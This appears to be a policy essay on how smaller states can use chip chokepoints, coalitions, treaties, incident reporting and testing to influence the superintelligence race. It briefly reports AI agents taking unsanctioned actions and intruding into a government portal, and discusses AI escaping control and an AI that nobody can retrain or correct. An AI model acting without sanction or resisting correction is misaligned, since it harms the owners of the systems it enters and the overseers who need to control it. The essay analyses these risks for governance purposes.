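An AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips placed next to the processor to feed it data. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of it, and the American company Micron makes most of the rest. If the two South Korean companies supplied 80% and chip makers held two months' stock, a halt to South Korean exports would cut production of AI chips by about four fifths in the third month. Micron could convert some of its other production lines, but a new memory factory takes two to three years to build.

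This threat, if carried out, would do harm sooner than a refusal to deliver new lithography machines, but South Korea is badly placed to make it. Its memory factories use American tools, and its army relies on American help against North Korea. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) says that even a cooperative coalition of smaller states could face licence conditions on AI chips, tariffs on semiconductors and pressure through security ties. Open coercion would presumably provoke a stronger response.

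### Japanese materials and equipment

Japanese companies dominate the supply of photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that chip factories put on silicon. It deteriorates within months, so customers can't rely on a large stockpile. Japan's Tokyo Electron also makes most of the machines that apply the coating. As with lithography, factories could keep using the machines they already have, at least until they needed parts.

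Japan tried something similar in 2019, when it restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea during a dispute over wartime forced labour. South Korea's chip factories kept running, and Seoul threatened to end an intelligence-sharing agreement. Liu (2026) notes in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* that South Korea then fostered its own suppliers. Once a country uses its chokepoint, its customers start paying for alternatives, so threatening to cut off supply usually gives it more leverage than doing so.

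Several countries acting together would be harder to punish than one. But Brookings opposes using their supply-chain positions to apply pressure, because that would invite the confrontation they want to avoid. It would rather show how much each side depends on the other, so that everyone has a reason for restraint.

Other countries can try to create chokepoints. Chatham House recommends that governments look for one or two promising niches and give themselves the power to block foreign takeovers of companies in them. According to Liu, Vietnam wants to raise its share of the world's chip packaging and testing from 1% to 8% in ten years. That could create many jobs, but customers could probably find other suppliers for the 8%.

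### Forethought's two-stage plan

Forethought, a research organisation, has published a plan for democracies that want to use their leverage before superintelligence makes it worthless. The author, who is based in Britain, expects American companies to build superintelligence and doesn't think that Britain, the rest of Europe, Japan, South Korea or Taiwan can catch up. But the author argues that the United States needs their help to stay ahead of China, and that they should demand something in return.

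In the first stage, they would seek the same commercial terms as American companies and comparable access for their armed forces. They could host data centres, buy stakes in AI companies and support American foreign policy in exchange for guarantees. They would also build factories, robots and power supplies, which become more valuable when AI is plentiful.

This might be enough to keep them prosperous. A better engine designed by AI earns little until someone builds it, and most of the world's factories, skilled workers and customers are outside the United States. If AI companies kept 20% of the gains and three quarters of the rest went to other countries, those countries would get 60% of the total. But their share would shrink if AI and robots replaced foreign workers and factories. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* warns that such automation in the superpowers would also deprive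 smaller states of much of their diplomatic leverage.

In Forethought's scenario, if Washington refused access, allies would threaten to sell their chips and chipmaking machines to China. The Netherlands could conceivably make that threat. Taiwan could hardly do so, since it would be arming the country most likely to invade it, and Japan and South Korea would also hesitate to strengthen China. So the threat would be least believable from countries that control some of the best chokepoints.

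The plan's most extreme proposal is to install "kill switches" in American data centres, which would let allies destroy the centres if the United States withdrew access. The aim is to deter the United States from doing so even after it no longer needs its allies. But destroying data centres would be far too drastic a response to an 18-day suspension, and an enemy who gained control of the switches could do enormous damage. It is hard to imagine an American president agreeing to the proposal.

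In the second stage, smaller states would insist on a superintelligence that refuses to help the United States or China overpower them. The United States could grow as rich as it liked but could not use its AI to take away smaller states' sovereignty. Forethought thinks this might appeal to the United States, which would give up little that it wants and gain peaceful relations with its allies.

The limit would be hard to make permanent. The United States would have to be unable to retrain the AI, replace it or destroy the computers it ran on. Forethought admits that this means irrevocably handing military and political power to AI, which Americans might consider insane. Foreign inspectors would have to establish who would win a struggle between the AI and the American government, which is much harder than checking how a developer trained a model. An AI that nobody can correct would also be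 a disaster if its developers had made a mistake.

Forethought suggests some steps that require less trust. Allies could ask to see the rules that developers set for government AI, and argue that military AI should obey international law. They would have to start early, because their leverage falls as the United States pulls ahead. These requests are worth making even if superintelligence never arrives. Forethought concedes that stronger middle powers could make war or a reckless race more likely, and that alerting governments to superintelligence could hasten its arrival.

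### Winning by using AI

In RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race*, Broderick McDonald, Connor Attridge and Alexandra MacEachern argue that having a slightly better model rarely matters as much as deploying a good one. A few military uses need the fastest system available, but a hospital or shipyard can do well with a model near the frontier. They want Britain and Canada to fund practical defence projects together, buy systems jointly, share tests and war games, and make it easy for specialists to work in either country. A company could then face one set of requirements in both markets.

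Adoption can rise quickly. The share of Singaporean businesses using AI rose from 4.3% in 2023 to 23.5% in 2025, according to Tech Edition's *Singapore expands SME AI and cybersecurity support under Digital Enterprise Blueprint* (2026). These figures don't measure how much those businesses gained from AI.

Every successful project also increases the damage a supplier could do by leaving. Forethought hopes that heavy use will make AI companies reluctant to cut a country off, but the two rarely depend on each other equally. A country might provide 0.2% of a company's revenue while running a fifth of its public offices on the company's model.

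Brookings proposes "modular sovereignty", in which smaller states would share whatever is too expensive for one of them, such as computing, large training runs and test centres, while each kept control of how it used the results. They would keep buying American chips and using Chinese open models where that was safe. The aim is to have alternatives in enough places that no single supplier can dictate terms.

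Brookings sees the best opportunity in AI for hospitals, power grids, railways, ports and factories, where a buyer may care more about who controls a system than about its price. Japan's Noetra project, which has 44 investors, is developing models for robots and industry. Its independence is limited, however, because its planned computing cluster needs about 27,500 Nvidia chips. Cheap industrial robots would be a poor target, because China installed 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024.

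The most practical part of the plan is government purchasing. Public bodies in the EU spend about €2 trillion a year, so committing 1% to suitable AI systems would create €20 billion of annual demand. By comparison, the EU's programme for large AI data centres offers up to €10 billion of public money in total. Firm orders would also help companies borrow. Brookings contrasts Airbus, which had customers and clear responsibility for delivery, with Gaia-X, a European cloud project that spent years on standards and never produced a rival to the American companies.

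Purchasing rules can also do harm. In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht worries that governments will force their ministries and businesses to use poor products to protect national champions. Brookings expects the plan to cost several hundred billion dollars over several years. That is roughly the scale of Leicht's frontier project, though more of the money would go into equipment that remains useful if the models fall behind.

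Washington may not tolerate even a project run by American allies. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter, reported by Reuters in August 2026, that says countries in Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain initiative, can't join "duplicative initiatives" with conflicting expectations. Its immediate target was a Chinese-led organisation, but the wording could also cover an allied project. Reuters couldn't establish whether Washington would send the letter.

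### Countries without a chokepoint

Singapore and Rwanda compiled the *AI Playbook for Small States* (2024) for countries that can't afford most of these plans. The playbook, published by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), collects examples from members of the Forum of Small States, a group of 108 countries. These members report that they have too little money, data and expertise, and that their domestic markets are too small to spread the cost of new systems.

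The guide starts with training. Estonia trains 10% of its public employees in AI each year and wants every public body to use AI by 2030. Singapore's technology training programme has taught 243,000 people new skills. Papua New Guinea plans to begin with land management, a sensible choice for a government that can manage only one serious project. Estonian officials recommend making software open so that other countries can reuse it, which would let a state with few programmers benefit from another state's work.

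None of the guide's four chapters is specifically about coping when a foreign supplier leaves. A small state needs a fallback for that situation. ORF Middle East judges that Chinese open-weight models are now good enough for most business tasks, at a fraction of the price of American commercial models. The Tony Blair Institute promises "deployment without dependency" in *Open Source AI Critical for Middle Powers' Global Standing*. That overstates the benefit, because the country still depends on someone else to publish the next model.

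Having several suppliers helps only if they won't all fail together. Suppose a ministry uses two companies, and each has a 5% chance of withdrawing its service in a given year. If the risks are independent, the ministry loses both in one year out of 400. If both companies obey the same government and its orders are the main danger, the ministry could lose both in close to one year out of 20. In late June 2026, most foreigners could not use the newest models from either Anthropic or OpenAI. A better pair would be an American service and an open model on a local computer, with the ministry's records in a format that both can use.

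Chatham House calls this mixture hedging and thinks it suits countries such as Singapore and Japan, which have the experts to manage it. A poorer country might share experts with its neighbours. Hedging may make both the United States and China distrust a country, especially over defence.

Small states can pool cyber defence too. Estonia hosts NATO's cyber defence centre, and RSIS (2025) argues that Estonia's credibility in digital government helps it influence how others use AI in security and public services. A regional team could warn all its members when one is attacked, and help a hospital that can't afford its own specialists install security patches.

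Shared testing would let countries check a model once, in several languages, before any of them bought it. It might also give them some influence. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) argues that when the great powers can't verify one another's claims about AI, technically capable states with trusted institutions can certify systems for others. Singapore already offers a testing programme, AI Verify. But testers need access to the models, and a company can refuse access to a country whose market it doesn't need.

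### Two countries lose access

Suppose the United States cuts off the Netherlands, which has ASML, and Uruguay, which has no comparable company, from an American frontier model. In each country, firms and public bodies that produce a tenth of national output rely on the model, and they produce 20% less without it. National output is therefore 2% lower each day the model is unavailable.

The Dutch have no fallback but use ASML to bargain, and regain access after 120 days. At 2% of output a day, they lose 2.4 days of output in total. Uruguay can't bargain and stays cut off for a year, but it has tested an open model in advance and switches to it after five days. If the open model recovers 80% of the loss, Uruguay loses 2% a day for five days and 0.4% a day for the other 360, about 1.5 days of output in total. If the model recovers only 20%, Uruguay loses 5.9 days.

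| | Days of output lost if an open model recovers 80% | Days of output lost if it recovers 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, no fallback, cut off for 120 days | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Netherlands, with fallback, cut off for 120 days | 0.6 | 1.9 |
| Uruguay, with fallback, cut off for a year | 1.5 | 5.9 |
| Uruguay, no fallback, cut off for a year | 7.3 | 7.3 |

Preparation is worth more to a smaller state than control of a chokepoint when cheap models are nearly as good as the best, but the leverage from a chokepoint matters more when the best models are much better.

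The table overstates the Dutch position, because it assumes that bargaining works and costs nothing. ASML's sales exceed €30 billion a year. Withholding a third of them for three months would delay €2.5 billion of sales, about three quarters of a day's Dutch output, not counting losses from any retaliation. Small Wars Journal (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about security in general, arguing that Taiwan's chip industry makes it valuable but leaves it unsure of outside help, whereas Finland combines a credible defence with close ties to its allies.

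The calculation also leaves out attacks on either country by someone who still has the better model. A downloaded model might not be enough to stop those attacks, so Uruguay would also need help from other countries' defenders.

Uruguay could still afford to prepare. Its economy produces about $80 billion a year, or $220 million a day. In the favourable case, a fallback saves 5.8 days of output during a year-long cut-off, worth about $1.3 billion. If such a cut-off had a 2% chance of starting each year, Uruguay could justify spending about $25 million a year on preparation. In the unfavourable case, it could justify only about $6 million. Either sum would pay for some computers and a team to test open models on them, but would be far too little for a frontier model.

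## Can smaller states restrain the race?

A tested open model would help Uruguay if its access to foreign AI were cut off, but it would not protect the country from a war between the superpowers over AI or a superintelligence that escaped its developers' control. Those dangers depend on decisions made in Washington, Beijing and a few companies. Some researchers therefore want smaller states to help stop the race rather than adapt to it, though they disagree about who should act first.

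### A coalition that starts without the superpowers

The most ambitious plan is in *How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence*, from Conjecture, an AI company in London, and ControlAI, a campaign group. The plan is an alternative to the "Vassal's Wager", which the same researchers described. Andrea Miotti (2026), ControlAI's founder, argues in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity.

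The agreement would take effect only when its members had at least 20% of world GDP and 20% of world population. Until then, a government would risk little by signing, and it could see how many others were serious before confronting a superpower.

Rich countries could meet the economic condition alone. *After the Rupture* (Rasmussen, 2026) proposes an alliance of seven democracies with around 30% of world GDP, though for purposes much wider than AI. The population condition is harder to meet, because the EU, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, South Korea and Japan together have less than 10% of the world's people. Adding India would be enough, but adding Indonesia, Nigeria and Brazil instead would leave the coalition about two percentage points short.

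Members would accept a separate system of inspections to check that none of them was working towards superintelligence. They would stop exporting AI hardware and software to countries outside the agreement and restrict imports of those countries' AI services. The Chemical Weapons Convention similarly limits members' trade with non-members in certain chemicals.

The pressure on outsiders would rise as their research became more dangerous. Members would agree on red lines in advance and attach a penalty to each, from tighter export controls through targeted sanctions and broad embargoes to complete economic isolation. They would act at once, so that the target could not easily single one of them out for retaliation. In the most extreme cases, they would treat the research itself as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence. The United Nations Charter allows self-defence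 "if an armed attack occurs". Lawyers already argue about whether a state may strike before an attack that is plainly coming, and applying the rule to a training run would stretch it much further.

As the coalition grew, staying outside would bring greater disadvantages. The planners hope each superpower would eventually see joining first as a chance to isolate the other.

Members would suffer heavy losses from the start, because restricting American AI services would subject them to the cut-off that many of them feared in June. On the figures used above for the Netherlands and Uruguay, permanently losing access would reduce annual output by 0.4% if open models offset 80% of the loss, and by 1.6% if they offset 20%.

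The planners concede that a superpower that thinks superintelligence is near may accept even total isolation for a chance at lasting victory. The coalition would then have only force left, and Canada, for example, seems very unlikely to bomb a data centre in Texas. So the plan has to succeed early, while the penalties are still economic and the danger is still easy to doubt.

### Leicht's objections

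Leicht is the harshest critic. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, he calls the plan admirably honest about what it would take to stop the superpowers, and thinks these requirements show that smaller states can't do it.

Leicht expects members to defect because the rewards would be so large. Washington could offer a wavering government lower tariffs or privileged access to models, and that government could leave while the others carried on. The members would also have very different politics. He adds that the plan has no "off-ramps", points at which a coalition in trouble could back down without losing everything it had staked.

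The targets would include the country that defends many of the members. Leicht thinks foreign attempts to regulate the American economy without consulting American voters would offend Americans and make them distrust anyone at home who argued for AI safety. Governments short of money and influence would also resent advice to spend both on a global mission.

Leicht's last objection is that market access becomes weaker leverage each time a government uses it, because each later attempt meets resistance sooner. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, changed how companies handled data far beyond Europe. He attributes such successes partly to officials being able to settle the details before politicians abroad took much notice. AI is now one of the most closely watched subjects in politics, and a company that dislikes a European rule can ask the White House to retaliate.

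A numerical example shows when a country would gain by defecting. Suppose membership costs it 1% of its national income a year for ten years, or 10% of one year's income in total. Suppose also that its departure would lower the coalition's chance of success by half a percentage point, and that its leaders see a 10% chance that an unrestrained race will destroy the country. Staying then reduces that danger by 0.05 percentage points. If the leaders value the country's survival at 50 years' income, that reduction is worth 2.5% of a year's income, a quarter of the cost of membership, so the country gains by leaving. If they put the danger at 50%, the reduction is worth 12.5%, and they should stay.

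Supporters of the plan propose very heavy penalties for leaving, but the governments imposing them would be under the same American pressure. Their better answer is that members must sincerely believe in the danger. A government that expects to end up under foreign control even if superintelligence succeeds won't leave in exchange for a tariff cut. Leicht's own programme of defences against misuse and better economic policy would be useful in many futures, but it would not stop a superintelligence that had escaped control. Someone who thinks such an escape is likely can reasonably prefer a plan that is unlikely to work to one that doesn't address the problem.

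The lack of an exit is the easiest fault to fix. Members could agree to lift penalties in stages as a superpower accepted inspections, and to allow orderly withdrawal. Defection is much harder to prevent, because it depends on what dozens of governments believe about a technology that doesn't exist yet.

### A draft that starts with the United States and China

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that sets out the inspections the coalition would need. It was written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that has long warned of human extinction from AI. The United States and China would lead the treaty and would initially be the only members of its executive council.

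The treaty would ban any new training run above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. Existing models could stay in use.

| Training run | Operations | Compared with the ban |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (China) | About 4 × 10^24 | 4 times the limit |
| gpt-oss-120B (United States) | About 5 × 10^24 | 5 times the limit |
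| Apertus (Switzerland) | About 6.3 × 10^24 | 6 times the limit |
| American reporting threshold of 2023 | 10^26 | 100 times the limit |

A ban meant for the largest AI projects would therefore also have stopped Switzerland's modest public model. Scher and colleagues chose a low training limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and negotiators could change that limit.

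Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second per chip, 16 chips would take about 18 days to reach 10^22 operations and about five years to reach 10^24. A hidden cluster this small would pose little threat, so inspectors could concentrate on large ones.

Restraining the race would first require finding the chips. Intelligence agencies and police would combine sales records, electricity use, tips from whistleblowers and surprise inspections, and chip factories would report new production. Inspectors would then need continuous physical access to the sites to tell whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant devices on the chips could later replace some of the inspectors.

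Limits on computing would become less effective over time without limits on research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third every year. At that rate, a run of 10^24 operations in five years would achieve what takes about 2.4 × 10^26 today, which is well above the old American threshold. The treaty would therefore also prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer. Perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such work, and governments would interview them and protect whistleblowers. This is the most intrusive part of the draft, and Scher and colleagues accept that it could help authoritarian governments, but they think a race would concentrate power even more.

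MIRI's *Summary* of the draft lists procedures for disputes, amendments and withdrawal. If sanctions failed against a state building superintelligence, other states could carry out narrow cyber or military operations against its facilities. This is close to the coalition's claim of self-defence, but far more believable because the American and Chinese armed forces would back it.

Other countries would mostly follow the leaders. They would accept the same limits and inspections, and in return could get security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Countries that stayed out could not buy AI chips from members. States with significant power or leverage over AI development, presumably including the Netherlands and Taiwan, might later join the executive council. But Scher and colleagues want few governments to have a say over changes, so that the council can act quickly.

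A milder plan would also begin with the superpowers. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a proposal for a "verified slowdown", in which companies in several countries would keep improving their models but spread the improvements over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. Smaller states might find this easier to accept, since they would still get better models for their hospitals and factories. But inspectors would have to measure the pace of progress, which is harder than enforcing a fixed limit on training.

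### What Washington and Beijing have agreed so far

The two governments have begun to talk about AI, but not about anything as strict as either plan. Trump and Xi agreed to start an official dialogue when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said one aim was to keep powerful models away from non-state actors.

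In September, during Xi's visit to Washington, the United States and China agreed to add a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) points out that the White House text gave no starting date and didn't say which incidents would count or what each side would disclose. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggests that the channel would likely be used if an AI agent from one country broke into systems in the other. He says each government would first have to make its companies report serious incidents. By November, Bessent also expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

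Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi asked for more coordination on AI safety and said AI must always remain under human control. Trump opposed global regulation, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) says they agreed on basic safety limits but does not specify them, so the claim needs confirmation from one of the governments.

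No published account of the dialogue includes a third country as a participant. Russia's leader did join the American and Chinese leaders in Shenzhen, but the declaration concerned nuclear war and the spread of nuclear weapons, according to *APEC Summit* (2026) by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Australia, whose Medicare portal an American agent entered in June, would learn nothing from a channel that connects only Washington and Beijing. It could reasonably ask both governments to pass on any warning about systems on its territory. This would be a small commitment and wouldn't require them to admit a third country to the dialogue.

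### Who should move first?

Starting with the superpowers is more plausible than starting with the coalition, even if neither treaty is likely soon. The MIRI draft needs the agreement of two governments, which together have authority over nearly all the leading laboratories, while the coalition needs dozens of governments, many of them dependent on American protection, to restrict trade with the United States before either superpower has acted. Ireland's nuclear resolution succeeded only once both superpowers wanted it.

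A US president would have to accept limits on American companies and foreign checks on them. Voters may be less of an obstacle than Trump's speeches suggest. Roussel and colleagues cite polls in which 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. The Future of Life Institute, which wants a ban, ran the original poll, but a Reuters/Ipsos poll supported the finding. Even so, people who agree with such a statement can still base their votes on other issues, such as the price of petrol.

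Beijing would have to admit inspectors to its data centres and believe that a pause was not a trick to keep China second. Chris McGuire, a former American official quoted by VOA, says China is close enough to think it can catch up. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington restricted remote access to some advanced chips, which must have increased Chinese suspicion. The MIRI draft does offer China something, because the United States would give up its lead, but that would make it harder to win support for the draft in Washington.

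Smaller states would have more influence after the superpowers stopped AI development. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcing the limits elsewhere, the next country might take a couple of years to catch up. France or South Korea could then ask for something in return for promising to stop too. That promise would get them little today, but governments could decide now what they would ask for, such as a vote on changes to the limits.

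Some smaller states could also use their place in the chip supply chain to take part early. MIRI argues that a coalition controlling advanced chips, chip factories and cloud services could enforce a halt without every country's agreement. The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan do much of the manufacturing, but American companies design most of the chips and run most of the large cloud services, so a coalition without the United States would have only part of what it needs.

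### Sharing reports of incidents

Smaller states can tell one another what AI agents have done on their networks without waiting for a treaty. Suppose an agent enters systems in twenty countries, and each country has a 5% chance of noticing. If those chances are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one country will notice. If that country shares what it found, the others can check their own logs for an intrusion they might otherwise never discover.

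*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined laws, guidance, strategies and bills through July 2026. The sample includes the EU, Brazil, India, Japan and Kenya. The study found no provision for reporting serious incidents involving general-purpose AI in Canada, Taiwan or Switzerland. Where reporting is required, it tends to go through channels set up for other purposes.

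The definition of a serious incident also matters. Schwab and colleagues use the OECD's, which requires harm such as death, a serious violation of rights or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The Medicare breach probably did too little harm to qualify, but harmless intrusions are often the best warning of harmful ones. Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by agents in ten evaluation runs, according to the survey. A shared register should include near misses and let officials group small incidents that have the same cause.

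This step can work without the American or Chinese government taking part. It works less well for incidents that only the developer can see, because a reporting law may cover companies that want customers in the country that passes it, but not a secret foreign military programme.

### Tests and domestic laws

Many countries have set up institutions to test AI but given them little power. In a survey, Schwab and colleagues found 136 provisions on evaluating or verifying general-purpose AI, of which six were legally binding. Two of those six, in EU and South Korean law, applied to the company that built the model, though the survey's abstract lists only the EU as imposing a binding evaluation duty on developers. Ninety of the 136 provisions let developers or users assess themselves. Eleven jurisdictions had a testing body, but only the EU's AI Office could act on its findings.

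Britain's institute could run its cyberattack tests without such power, but only on models that companies chose to submit, and it could not make a company change one. If several countries tested models jointly, a refusal would embarrass a company more. It could also lose the company government sales if those countries agreed not to buy untested models. Japan already uses purchasing rules this way. They bind only companies that sell to the government, but they require checks before a system's release and after a major update.

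Across the whole survey, 22% of provisions were in binding law. Nearly four times as many prohibitions covered what people do with a system as covered what the system can do. Rules on use can punish a fraudster who fakes a voice, but they come too late if someone uses a model to help make a pathogen. Of 39 absolute bans, 27 specified no way to detect violations.

These findings partly support Leicht, who argues that Europe's AI Act has faltered and that enforcement against a frontier developer would collapse under American pressure. Schwab and colleagues reply that the published record isn't enough to judge his case properly. Their survey doesn't settle it either, because they recorded what the rules require and not whether companies obey them. They also left out defence. They based their categories partly on EU law, which helps explain why the EU scores so well.

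Whether one country's rules improve safety elsewhere depends on what companies have to change. The survey cites an argument that the AI Act won't have the GDPR's reach because developers can sell the same model everywhere and write extra documents only for Europe. The counterargument is that many safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, and making a separate model for each market would be expensive. If so, a Kenyan customer could benefit from a European safeguard, though the code binds only the companies that sign it.

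The size of the market limits this influence. If Europe provided a fifth of a company's profit, the company might accept rules that cost it a tenth. But it would not give up superintelligence to keep that profit if it believed winning the race was worth far more than its whole business. Smaller states can therefore use domestic laws to get tests, reports and safer products without the superpowers' help, but they can't stop competitors who are determined to race.

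### The United Nations

In September 2025, researchers and public figures called on governments to agree by the end of 2026 on "red lines" for AI, meaning uses or behaviour too dangerous to allow anywhere. Leicht doubts that most of the politicians who matter have heard of the call. It had very little chance of American support because of Trump's position in Shenzhen.

Governments don't yet agree on what a ban would cover. Schwab and colleagues found loss of control described in four incompatible ways. The United Arab Emirates' ethics guidance rules out AI that hurts or deceives people on its own initiative, while New South Wales asks for limits on self-replication and a working kill switch. India wants human approval for critical actions, and the EU's code commits developers not to proceed under certain conditions. Smaller states could agree on one definition and one test without anyone's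 permission. If the superpowers later wanted a treaty, negotiators could start from that definition and test.

China says it wants the United Nations at the centre of AI governance, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Beijing risks little by taking this position while Washington rejects it. Either country can veto a binding decision in the Security Council. No state has a veto in the General Assembly, but its resolutions can't compel a state to stop training a model. A treaty without the superpowers would probably resemble the nuclear ban treaty, which no nuclear-armed state has joined.

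The United Nations can still give smaller states information they couldn't easily gather alone. In 2025 the General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance open to all member states. Countries without a testing institute can use the panel's assessments to judge companies' claims. Smaller states also need a forum where they can be heard. The Council of Europe's convention is the only binding international treaty on AI, and Schwab and colleagues note that no African country was among the 11 non-members of the Council that helped negotiate it.
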